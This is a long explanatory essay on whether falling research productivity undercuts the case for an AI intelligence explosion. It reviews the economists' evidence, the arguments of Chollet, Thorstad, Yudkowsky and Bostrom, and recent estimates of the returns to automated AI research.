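# Diminishing research returns as an objection to an intelligence explosion

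## What does it mean that ideas are getting harder to find?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration in the growth of AI systems' abilities, driven by AI systems that improve AI systems. The British mathematician I. J. Good named it in the mid-1960s in a short argument. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), calls that argument perhaps the best-known version of the idea. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people could. The better machine could presumably do the same again, and human intelligence would be "left far behind".

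Good's premises leave open how much work each improvement to AI takes. Discoveries tend to get harder as a field advances. If the work needed for each improvement grows faster than AI's capacity to do it, progress slows down instead of exploding. Thorstad and the AI researcher François Chollet both make this objection, citing the record of human research.

Research effort is the amount of work that goes into research, by people or machines, adjusted for its quality. Research productivity is the rate of progress per unit of research effort. Fishing out is the tendency of researchers to make the easy discoveries first, leaving the harder ones for later. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a deep pond and keeping every catch. The gullible fish near the surface are caught first, and the wait between bites grows from minutes to hours, then to days or weeks. Economists can measure a fall in research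 productivity. Fishing out is one explanation for it, and much of the dispute is about whether that explanation is right.

### How economists measured it

The standard evidence comes from four economists, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, start from an equation that sits inside many theories of economic growth:

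growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. The growth rate is that of whatever a field tries to improve, such as the density of transistors on a chip or the yield of an acre of corn. To count researchers, Bloom, Jones and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, as they explained in an early draft (2017). This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, and it partly adjusts for talent, since less able researchers are paid less.

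The hypothesis under test is that research productivity stays constant, as many growth models assume. If it does, a fixed team of researchers can keep a technology improving at, say, 5 percent a year forever.

Moore's law is the cleanest test. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, growing roughly 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining this rate in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If research productivity had stayed constant, the same number of researchers would have been enough. Instead, it fell eighteen-fold, at about 7 percent a year, so the same research effort that produced 35 percent growth in 1971 would have produced a little under 2 percent in 2014.

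Research productivity fell in the other cases too. Yields of the major US crops grew steadily at about 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. In the 2017 draft, research productivity in cancer, measured by deaths averted, fell by about 5 percent a year, and research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of a large sample of firms.

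Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the US economy as a whole had fallen by a factor of 48 since the 1930s, while research effort had risen 23-fold. They measured the whole economy because research productivity could fall within every technology but hold steady overall if people kept inventing new ones, such as steam, then electricity, then semiconductors. New product lines had not been enough to prevent the overall decline.

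Thorstad adds two cases, from medicine and agriculture. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Julian Alston and colleagues reported in 2000 that spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15 percent. Together, those two changes imply that research productivity nearly halved in twenty years.

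The evidence so far concerns technology. For basic science, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen surveyed scientists, who compared pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries and picked the more important one. They described the results in a 2018 article in The Atlantic, *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*. Physicists favoured work from the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics was developed, over work from later decades. In chemistry and medicine, scientists rated later work about the same as earlier work or slightly better. Since science had many times more people and money by the end of the century, even equal ratings imply falling productivity. The survey is weaker evidence than the chip data because later research has had more time to build on older discoveries, and because Nobel Prizes cover only the very top discoveries.

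### Falling productivity is not slowing growth

People often confuse three claims: that progress is linear, that productivity per researcher is falling, and that growth is slowing. Moore's law shows how much these claims differ.

Linear progress means adding the same absolute amount every year. By Thorstad's figures, the best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If chipmakers had kept adding 1,750 transistors a year, the pace of the first doubling, the best chip of 2022 would have had only about 91,000, so progress was far from linear. Growth did not slow between 1971 and 2014 either, since the percentage rate held steady. Many forecasters expect the doubling to end in the 2020s, and some think it already has, but any such slowdown came after productivity had fallen eighteen-fold. Only the claim that productivity per researcher fell is true of the whole period.

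Chip density kept doubling on schedule because the industry kept adding researchers. Between 1971 and 2014 density doubled about 21 times while research effort rose eighteen-fold, so each doubling took roughly 14 percent more researchers than the one before. That is a surprisingly small increase. The fall in research productivity looks steep because there were so many doublings. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity fell so quickly in semiconductors because effort rose so quickly, which would have used up the available ideas sooner.

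Falling research productivity does not by itself predict a slowdown. The essay *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* says the rate of progress depends on both how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly people get better at finding them. According to the essay, growth has mostly accelerated over the long run of history, so people have usually got better at finding ideas faster than ideas have got harder to find. An intelligence explosion would require that gap to persist and widen.

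### Is it really the ideas?

Critics have mostly accepted the numbers and disputed the interpretation, but the numbers are also open to question. The 2017 draft put the rise in chip research at more than 75-fold, and the published paper put it at 18-fold. Productivity falls greatly in both versions, but the fourfold difference shows that the estimate depends heavily on whose research one counts.

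One objection, raised in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* commentary on the paper, is that constant percentage growth may be the wrong benchmark. If productivity in chips is measured by transistors added per researcher, instead of percentage growth per researcher, it rose more than 100,000-fold. The economists say they chose percentages deliberately, because growth theory has to explain steady exponential growth. Percentages also seem right for an intelligence explosion, because the question there is about proportions. If AI systems do the research, doubling their efficiency doubles the research effort, and what matters is whether that is enough to bring the next doubling sooner.

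A more serious complaint is that the data cannot single out ideas as the culprit. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* compares the economy to a car that burns more and more fuel without accelerating any faster. The engine may have inherent limits. Or the car may be going uphill. Bloom and colleagues' model has room for several such explanations, which a simplified version makes visible:

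growth rate of output = σ × α × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here R is research effort, A is the stock of ideas already found, and α is a constant. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ is below 1 if extra researchers duplicate one another's work, and σ measures how strongly new ideas raise output. Bloom and colleagues hold λ and σ at 1 and attribute the whole discrepancy to β, which gives a β of around 3 for the US economy. But a β of 1.5 with a λ of 0.5 would fit steady growth just as well, because the data determine only the size of β relative to λ and σ.

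This is a good point, but it is easy to overstate. If the parameters stay fixed over time, β cannot be zero unless additional researchers contribute nothing. To deny fishing out altogether, a critic has to argue that something else got steadily worse, such as scientific institutions or the process of bringing research to market. The essay does not establish this, and its sequel, *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, concedes that the essay proved only that something is getting harder, without identifying what.

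Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to fill the gap by measuring ideas directly. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tracked the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose, but firms' growth, controlling for growth in patents, declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay on the 2025 version of the study, reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50 percent since 1977, though the data are noisy enough that the rise itself is uncertain. It also reports that breakthrough patents per research dollar had tripled. Breakthrough patents are those whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, and they include the telephone and frozen food.

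On this account, researchers are as inventive as ever, but the economy has become worse at using what they invent. If a seed company bred a better seed that farmers never planted, a study of crop yields would count that as a failure of research. Asterisk blames weaker competition in particular, because productive firms no longer take market share from unproductive ones as they once did. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on patents. Using census data on US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, they found that the effect of research spending on firms' productivity had risen sharply.

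This changes the picture considerably for the economy as a whole, where the 48-fold fall is no longer a safe measure of how much harder ideas have become to find. But patent counts don't measure percentage improvements in a technology, so the supply of patents could hold steady while each one improves its technology by less. A firm's return on research may also include business taken from its rivals, which adds nothing to the total return across firms.

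The market explanation does not apply to the chip data. Transistor density is a physical property of the chip, regardless of who buys it or how competitive the industry is. Some of the eighteen-fold fall may reflect duplicated work or waste, but slow adoption cannot explain why research spending rose for a product whose makers hit their target every two years. The new work casts the least doubt on the chip case, which is also the one that most resembles AI research.

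### From human researchers to machines

All the figures so far are for human researchers, and some of what slows people down would slow an AI system less or not at all. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams, and he argued that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. This burden of knowledge would show up in Bloom and colleagues' data as falling research productivity. An AI system that has already learned the literature can be copied, so the copies would not need years of study to catch up. Thorstad grants "a sliver of truth" to this point but holds that fishing out, the using up of easy improvements, is a feature of the problem and so would affect machines too.

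The human record probably overstates the difficulty that machines would face, because part of the historical decline seems to come from human learning rather than from the problems themselves. Nobody has measured how large that part is. Research returns also vary a great deal between fields, so a figure for corn or cancer is a poor guide to AI. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that the US economy as a whole gets only about a third of a doubling in efficiency from each doubling of research effort, while software may do several times better.

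The largest difference between the historical data and Good's argument is in how research effort grows. In the United States it rose by about 4.3 percent a year from the 1930s, because governments and firms chose to spend more and universities trained more people. None of that extra effort came directly from the discoveries. A better strain of corn, for example, cannot do research on corn. In Good's argument, the discoveries themselves supply the new researchers, and the historical data include no field where that happened.

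## What do Chollet and Thorstad argue, and how have critics replied?

Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, argued that science makes only linear progress even though the number of scientists grows exponentially. He wrote that physicists did not understand physics fifty times better in 1990 than in 1940, and that computers had become a million times faster since 1960 while algorithms had become only a few times better. These comparisons were impressions rather than measurements, and Chollet built a small simulation to explain them.

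The simulation models a scientific field with 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact between 0 and 100 and takes a random amount of effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another. Each has 100 points of effort for a whole career and picks the remaining discoveries that give the most total impact for that effort. Over 100 runs, the first researcher contributed an average of 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that science gets exponentially harder.

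The three averages do not show an exponential decline, in which each researcher would achieve the same fraction of what the previous one did. The second researcher achieved 39 percent as much as the first, but the third achieved 79 percent as much as the second. If the third had also achieved only 39 percent as much, it would have scored about 120 points.

The running totals (801, 1,111 and 1,357) are much closer to a square-root rule, under which four times as many researchers achieve twice as much. This rule follows from the set-up. Suppose researchers take every discovery whose impact is at least t times its effort, where t is 1 or more. Doubling t halves both the number of discoveries that qualify and their average effort, so total effort falls to a quarter while total impact halves. Under this rule, the tenth researcher contributes about 130 points. If each researcher's contribution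 had instead fallen by the same proportion as it did from the first to the second, the tenth would contribute less than one point.

Researchers in the simulation achieve less and less because the pool of discoveries is finite and they start with those that offer the most for the effort. The 100 discoveries require about 5,000 points of effort in total, so around fifty careers would exhaust the field. Chollet acknowledges that progress would be proportional to effort if the supply of discoveries were infinite.

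### The AI that runs out of discoveries

Chollet's second model is of an AI that does research on itself. Its first discovery takes a time ΔT and adds an amount of knowledge K. The AI then works faster in proportion to all the knowledge it has accumulated, but each new discovery adds less than the last, by a constant factor f greater than 1. In slightly simplified notation, the rate of progress at the Nth discovery is:

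rate of progress = (s × C ÷ ΔT) × (K ÷ f^N)

Here C is the AI's accumulated knowledge, and s sets how much that knowledge speeds up its work. The first bracket is the AI's speed, and the second is the size of its newest discovery. Chollet concludes that progress falls exponentially towards zero.

This result follows from the assumption about f. If f is 2, successive discoveries add K, then K/2, then K/4, and so on, so the total cannot exceed 2K however long the AI works. Its speed levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, so the AI has to stall.

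Chollet says his simulation validates the constant factor, but it produces something close to the square-root rule. Under that rule, the AI's growing speed exactly offsets its shrinking discoveries, so it would progress at a constant rate until the pool ran low. If its discoveries shrank a little more slowly, its progress would accelerate.

Chollet concedes that an AI with exponentially growing computing resources could make linear progress or better, and that an AI with enough big discoveries ahead of it could progress exponentially at first. The second concession weakens his case considerably, because an intelligence explosion only requires that early phase to last long enough.

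Chollet also anticipates the objection that new fields open up new pools of discoveries, as the invention of the transistor did. He replies that paradigm shifts come from a finite pool too, so the supply of discoveries expands only linearly. This applies the same model one level up and repeats its assumption without supporting it. Chollet did tell readers to take the model as "something you've read on a random blog". He later added a note citing Collison and Nielsen's article as supporting data, but a survey about Nobel Prizes cannot show whether the decline is exponential.

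### The 2017 essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet returned to the subject in a 2017 essay, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that self-improving systems are common: manufacturing robots help make better manufacturing robots, and investors who make money have more to invest. In his view, these systems do not explode, because when one part improves, other parts become bottlenecks and opposing forces arise. A brain with smarter parts, for example, would have more trouble coordinating them.

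Chollet suggests that science may be the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI. He describes its progress as linear, with physics advancing about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields. He also claims that human brains have never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI, because people's ability to solve problems lies mostly in their shared tools and culture.

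Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had written that no complex real-world system keeps multiplying by a constant factor, and Yudkowsky replied that the world economy does. He argued that every input the economy needs must have kept up with its growth, or people found a way around the shortage, which is why the world did not run out of wheat in 1200.

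That is a good answer to the general claim, since exponential growth sometimes happens despite bottlenecks. But it is not much evidence for an intelligence explosion, which requires growth to speed up. Bloom and colleagues also found that modern economies have needed a rapidly growing number of researchers to keep their growth steady.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that machines could avoid the burden of knowledge by copying existing knowledge. But copying old discoveries does not make new ones easier to make.

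Yudkowsky's reply about brains is stronger. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, because the experiments would hold them back. Chollet's claim would require almost no speed-up, which is hard to believe. But Yudkowsky also concedes a severe bottleneck, since his guess implies that 95 percent of the potential gain is lost.

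Chollet also argued that only a whole civilisation can build a superhuman AI, so no single AI could build a better one by itself. Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything human players knew. So one system can outdo the accumulated work of many people. But a game of Go takes very little computation and always ends with a clear result. Large training experiments, unlike some other AI research, don't provide feedback that good.

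Yudkowsky wrote of scientific progress, "I broadly agree with respect to recent history." He blamed the slowdown mostly on human bureaucracies, which he did not expect to hamper a single unified AI, though he allowed that physics might be running out of discoveries. The causes of the slowdown in the economists' data are disputed in the same way. If institutions caused it, machines might avoid it, but a laboratory running thousands of AI researchers in parallel would also have something like an institution to manage.

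### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad does not claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He argues that its defenders carry a heavy burden of proof and have not met it. His target, which he calls the singularity hypothesis, is that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it surpasses people by as much as people surpass mice. Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

- Such an ambitious claim needs unusually strong evidence.
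- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A single slow component can hold up a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the remaining tenth, they can make the whole algorithm at most ten times faster.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics limit hardware. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Neil Thompson and colleagues found in 2022 that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

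The arithmetic about bottlenecks is right if the tenths are shares of running time. When nine hours of a ten-hour job shrink to nothing, one hour remains. But Thorstad goes further in his summary, claiming that one bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion. In his example, the bottleneck limits the speed-up to tenfold, which would still be enormous for AI research.

The comparison with computing power depends partly on the choice of scale. In chess, players' ratings reflect their odds of winning, and every 400 points multiplies those odds by about ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a better measure of intelligence, which is fair. But for an intelligence explosion, the relevant measure is how much research an AI system can do. He also accepts that the slow gains might reflect the rising difficulty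 of each improvement. In that case, they are not an independent reason to doubt an intelligence explosion.

### Problems, agents and research effort

Thorstad expects fishing out to affect machines too because it is "a feature of problems, not agents". Machines that replaced human researchers would still face the harder problems left after the easier ones had been solved.

This seems right, but it settles less than it appears to, because Thorstad's claim concerns only "the rate at which fixed research inputs produce increases in machine intelligence", as he explains in a footnote. It doesn't cover how much research effort the machines will supply, which in an intelligence explosion would grow with each improvement.

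Suppose each doubling of AI systems' research ability takes 50 percent more work than the one before, but also lets them do twice as much work each month. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third a little under 7. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the one before, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows down only in the second.

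Thorstad warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. That is true, but research effort compounds over the same rounds. After ten doublings in the faster case above, the next doubling takes about 58 times as much work as the first, but the AI systems can do 1,024 times as much work as they could at the start.

Thorstad once wrote on his blog that if each doubling is harder than the last, the pace will steadily slow even when AI systems do all the research. That doesn't follow, as the example shows, and he doesn't repeat the claim in the published paper. He needs evidence that research effort will grow too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty. Bottlenecks and physical limits are better arguments for that than fishing out is.

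Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI raised a similar objection in May 2024, in the comments on Riley Harris's *Summary* (2024) of Thorstad's paper. Sevilla pointed out that growth can accelerate in standard economic models despite strong diminishing returns to innovation, if AI can replace people in most useful tasks and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers.

Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle, and that "of course they aren't". He wrote that anyone can overcome them by assuming enough growth elsewhere, and that he was asking for a strong argument that such growth would occur. He added that his paper was about technology, while Sevilla's models were about the economy, where most specialists remain sceptical. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, answered that the two are hard to separate, since economists generally regard new technology as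 the main source of long-run growth.

Thorstad is right that a model of the whole economy cannot establish how fast AI will improve. But the logic of Sevilla's objection applies to AI as well as to the economy, and Thorstad accepts that logic. Fishing out, the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as the easier ones are used up, is therefore only a reason to ask for evidence about research effort.

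### Have the philosophers met the burden of proof?

Thorstad examines two well-known defences of the singularity hypothesis. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises at least in proportion. He cited Alan Turing, who had a fairly small advantage over ordinary people as a designer but helped to create the computer, while most people created nothing comparable.

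Thorstad objects that this is one example from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, and that using it this way conflates intelligence with skill in design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably cleverer than he was and still did not invent the computer. These objections succeed, because a single case can't establish what "always" happens. But they do not show that proportionality fails at the level AI has reached.

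The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more detailed argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom calls research effort "optimisation power" and the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence "recalcitrance". If AI systems do the research and optimisation power is proportional to their intelligence, I, then constant recalcitrance makes intelligence grow exponentially. Bostrom assumes instead that recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, which makes the rate of improvement proportional to I². Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising and the equation gives infinite intelligence at a finite date.

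Bostrom justified the falling recalcitrance by supposing that AI systems would double in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant human effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad objects that doubling hardware is not the same as doubling intelligence, and that the research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteen-fold rather than staying constant.

The point about research effort is weaker than Thorstad suggests, because it mixes two measures. The effort needed for a fixed percentage gain rose eighteen-fold, but Bostrom defines recalcitrance by the effort needed for a fixed absolute gain. By that measure, chip research became more than 100,000 times as productive, so recalcitrance fell. Allowing for the extra researchers changes the growth rate from I² to roughly I^1.8, so growth is still hyperbolic.

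Only the objection about intelligence succeeds. If AI systems' abilities rose only linearly while transistor counts kept doubling, each equal step in ability took more research effort than the last, so recalcitrance was rising. The history of chips gives no reason to think that the ability to do AI research doubled every 18 months.

Bostrom's other suggestions include larger training datasets, faster hardware and a single clever insight in software. Thorstad considers the first two plausible but too modest to produce an explosion, and the third little more than a hope. On datasets, he notes that people can already learn from the Library of Congress, and that this has helped them only to a limited extent.

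### A weaker claim

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a co-author reply directly to criticisms like Thorstad's. They distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one that needs less ambitious assumptions about growth. They argue that the weak version has better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using data on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when growth would accelerate.

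The talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reached a similar conclusion about the philosophers' criticisms. The speaker considered the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable" but thought self-improvement could still change AI systems' abilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

Thorstad rejected the weak version of the hypothesis in an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, without naming the paper. He called the weak version "an entirely different claim" and accused its defenders of backing away from what people had said. He said that until recently everyone agreed the hypothesis meant accelerating growth and a fundamental break in human history.

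Thorstad has a point about the history, since Good's phrase "left far behind" does not describe a modest improvement. But the weak version could be true whatever earlier writers claimed, and Thorstad's argument from fishing out has much less force against it. He writes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". He is concerned with improvement over many orders of magnitude. A shorter burst of rapid progress could end long before the compounding difficulty became severe and still leave people little time to react.

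The strong version needs a different answer, because Davidson and his co-author support it with a model of growth. In the interview, Thorstad acknowledged that such counter-models exist and mentioned one from Epoch AI, but he did not discuss whether their assumptions were right. He said critics had more often responded by weakening the claim or turning to other arguments about the risks of AI.

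## Can automated researchers outrun diminishing returns?

In the simplest model of automated research, one number decides whether research effort grows fast enough to keep up with the rising difficulty. Epoch AI takes the model from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ ÷ A^β

A is the efficiency of AI systems, meaning how much research they can do with a given amount of computing power. E is research effort, and θ is a constant. As in Bloom and colleagues' equation for the economy, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ allows for duplicated work.

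The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. Roughly, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, r is efficiency's growth rate divided by effort's. Researchers can therefore estimate r from human research, before machines take over the work.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling their efficiency doubles the research they do, so E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

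growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as A rises, which is hyperbolic growth. If β is larger, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls as A rises. If they are equal, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate.

The table below is an illustration with λ set to 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | First three doublings |
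|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.64 times | 0.82 times | 12, 9.8 and 8.1 months |
| 0.83 | 2.3 times | 1.15 times | 12, 13.8 and 15.9 months |
| 0.32 | 8.7 times | 4.4 times | 12, 52 and 228 months |

All three rows have diminishing returns, but progress slows only in the last two. In the model's terms, Thorstad's claim about fishing out means only that β is above zero, while a slowdown requires β to be larger than λ.

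A field can have a high r even when its research productivity falls steeply. In Bloom and colleagues' chip data, about 21 doublings of density took just over four doublings of research effort, so r was about 5. This doesn't settle whether AI research can outrun diminishing returns, because a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without better chips.

### Estimates of r

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers measure how much each update improves its play. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, and measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. This gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is about one standard error below the threshold of 1, so it doesn't rule out a value above 1.

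Epoch AI's median estimates for four other kinds of software were all above 1:

- 1.1 for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under a set of constraints
- 1.4 for computer vision
- 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error
- 3.5 for SAT solvers, which check whether a logical formula can be true

These estimates look encouraging for an explosion, but none is significantly above 1, and each compares a single average growth rate with the number of people publishing in the field. The vision estimate concerns the computing power needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning estimate concerns the amount of experience a system needs. Neither measures the computing power needed to run AI researchers, which is what the threshold of 1 strictly applies to.

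All five estimates are well above the r for the US economy, which is about 0.32 on Bloom and colleagues' data and 0.25 in Epoch AI's replication. Even so, Epoch AI's *Estimating Idea Production* (Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, 2024) concludes that the data are not strong evidence that software alone could produce an explosion. Hardware and software had improved at similar rates, which suggests that better software may depend on better hardware.

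None of those estimates covered language models. Ho and Whitfill (2025) produced one that did in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by counting papers on language processing. Their central estimate was 1.89, with a 90 percent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. Even the bottom of the interval is above the threshold, which makes this the most favourable result for an explosion in any field close to frontier AI.

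But the estimate of r depends heavily on how one counts research effort. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that language models borrowed from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also used a second measure, based on the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. The growth rates they used imply an r slightly below 1, compared with nearly 2 when counting papers. Ho and Whitfill calculate that all their estimates fall below 1 if computing power makes up two-thirds of the research input and stops growing.

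*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the estimates based on papers. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Both conditions are hard to meet, and the first assumes the more favourable way of counting.

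The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), comes closer to measuring the right thing. It starts from how quickly the computing power needed to run a model with a fixed score on a graduate-level science test has fallen. After pooling this with three estimates based mainly on training, Tadepalli finds that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. That gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52.

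The growth rates that Tadepalli pools range from about 9 percent to more than threefold a year. The lowest comes from experiments in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs of language model. They found that most of the efficiency gained since 2012 came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. Excluding those innovations leaves growth of about 9 percent a year, and using that rate alone would put r at about 0.1. This is probably too pessimistic, since automated researchers could still find improvements suited to the scale they already have. But much of the past efficiency gain may have depended on growing computing power, which a software intelligence explosion would lack.

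### Adjusting for what the data leave out

Most of these estimates measure how much less compute it now takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Better software also lets AI systems do things they could not do before, which matters for research too. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson try to account for this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

Starting from estimates such as the 1.4 for computer vision, they suggest that improvements made after a model's main training, such as better prompts and tools, could up to double r. New capabilities could double it again. Their best guess is therefore roughly 1 to 4. They then halve this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had ever more computing power, which let them run more experiments and may have made easy discoveries available at each new scale of hardware.

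Eth and Davidson also show that progress can be very rapid for a while even if r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden made the adjustments one at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They began with the r of 1.4 for computer vision, doubled it to 2.8 to account for new capabilities, and raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. They then cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy discoveries at each new scale. They also assumed that r falls as software approaches its limits, which brought it to 1.2 by 2030.

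The result is sensitive to how much r is adjusted for new capabilities. Davidson and Houlden doubled it, choosing a factor between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. A factor of 1.7 would have given an r of about 1.0, right at the threshold for acceleration. To account for the uncertainty, they use a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates at first.

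### How much progress in a year?

Davidson and Houlden put this range into a simulation of what happens once AI can do all AI research. Computing power stays fixed, and three quantities largely determine the outcome:

- The initial speed-up, which is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research. Their range is 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research effort, r, with a median of 1.2.
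- The distance to the limits of software. They allow for efficiency gains between a millionfold and ten quadrillionfold, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress. As software approaches the limit, r falls to zero.

They admit that the last range is largely guesswork. They estimate how much more computation it would take to train the first fully automated researchers than a person needs to learn, then guess how far AI could improve on human learning.

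The simulation gives about a 60 percent chance that AI makes more than three years of overall progress, measured at the recent rate, within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it makes more than ten. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to computing power, so software alone would have to improve at six times its recent rate to produce three years of progress in one.

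The feedback loop contributes surprisingly little to these odds, which would be almost the same if research stayed at its initial sped-up pace. Under their range for the initial speed-up, the chance that it is at least sixfold is about 60 percent. The chance that it is at least twentyfold, enough for ten years of progress in one, is about 17 percent.

This happens partly because the simulation assumes that extra researchers working in parallel add little. At the median, doubling research labour raises the pace of progress by only about 23 percent. With an r of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency then takes only about 3 percent less time than the last. Some runs accelerate much more, but others slow down, and the two roughly cancel out.

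The forecast therefore depends mainly on the size of the initial jump, and there is little evidence for that size. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each human researcher. They cite several rough models and a survey of five AI researchers, who thought this would speed up overall progress by 2 to 20 times. They warn that weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements by then, though a version of the simulation with gradual automation gave similar results.

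If r is below 1, progress eventually slows, but a large initial jump could still compress several years of progress into one. To rule that out, a sceptic has to dispute the jump as well as argue that returns diminish.

### Before machines do everything

The threshold of r = 1 applies only if AI systems do all the research. Until they do, tasks that only people can do may slow down the rest of the research. Tadepalli models this case and finds that an explosion requires AI to become more efficient at the tasks it already does and to take over the remaining ones, both quickly enough.

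Neither making AI more efficient nor having it take over more tasks is enough alone to outrun diminishing returns. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks people still do limit the pace of research, and if it only takes over more tasks, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more and more work.

To estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this trend with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests and gets a return of 3.45, where 1 is again the threshold. The range is wide, from 0.60 to 8.22, but efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80 percent of his simulations.

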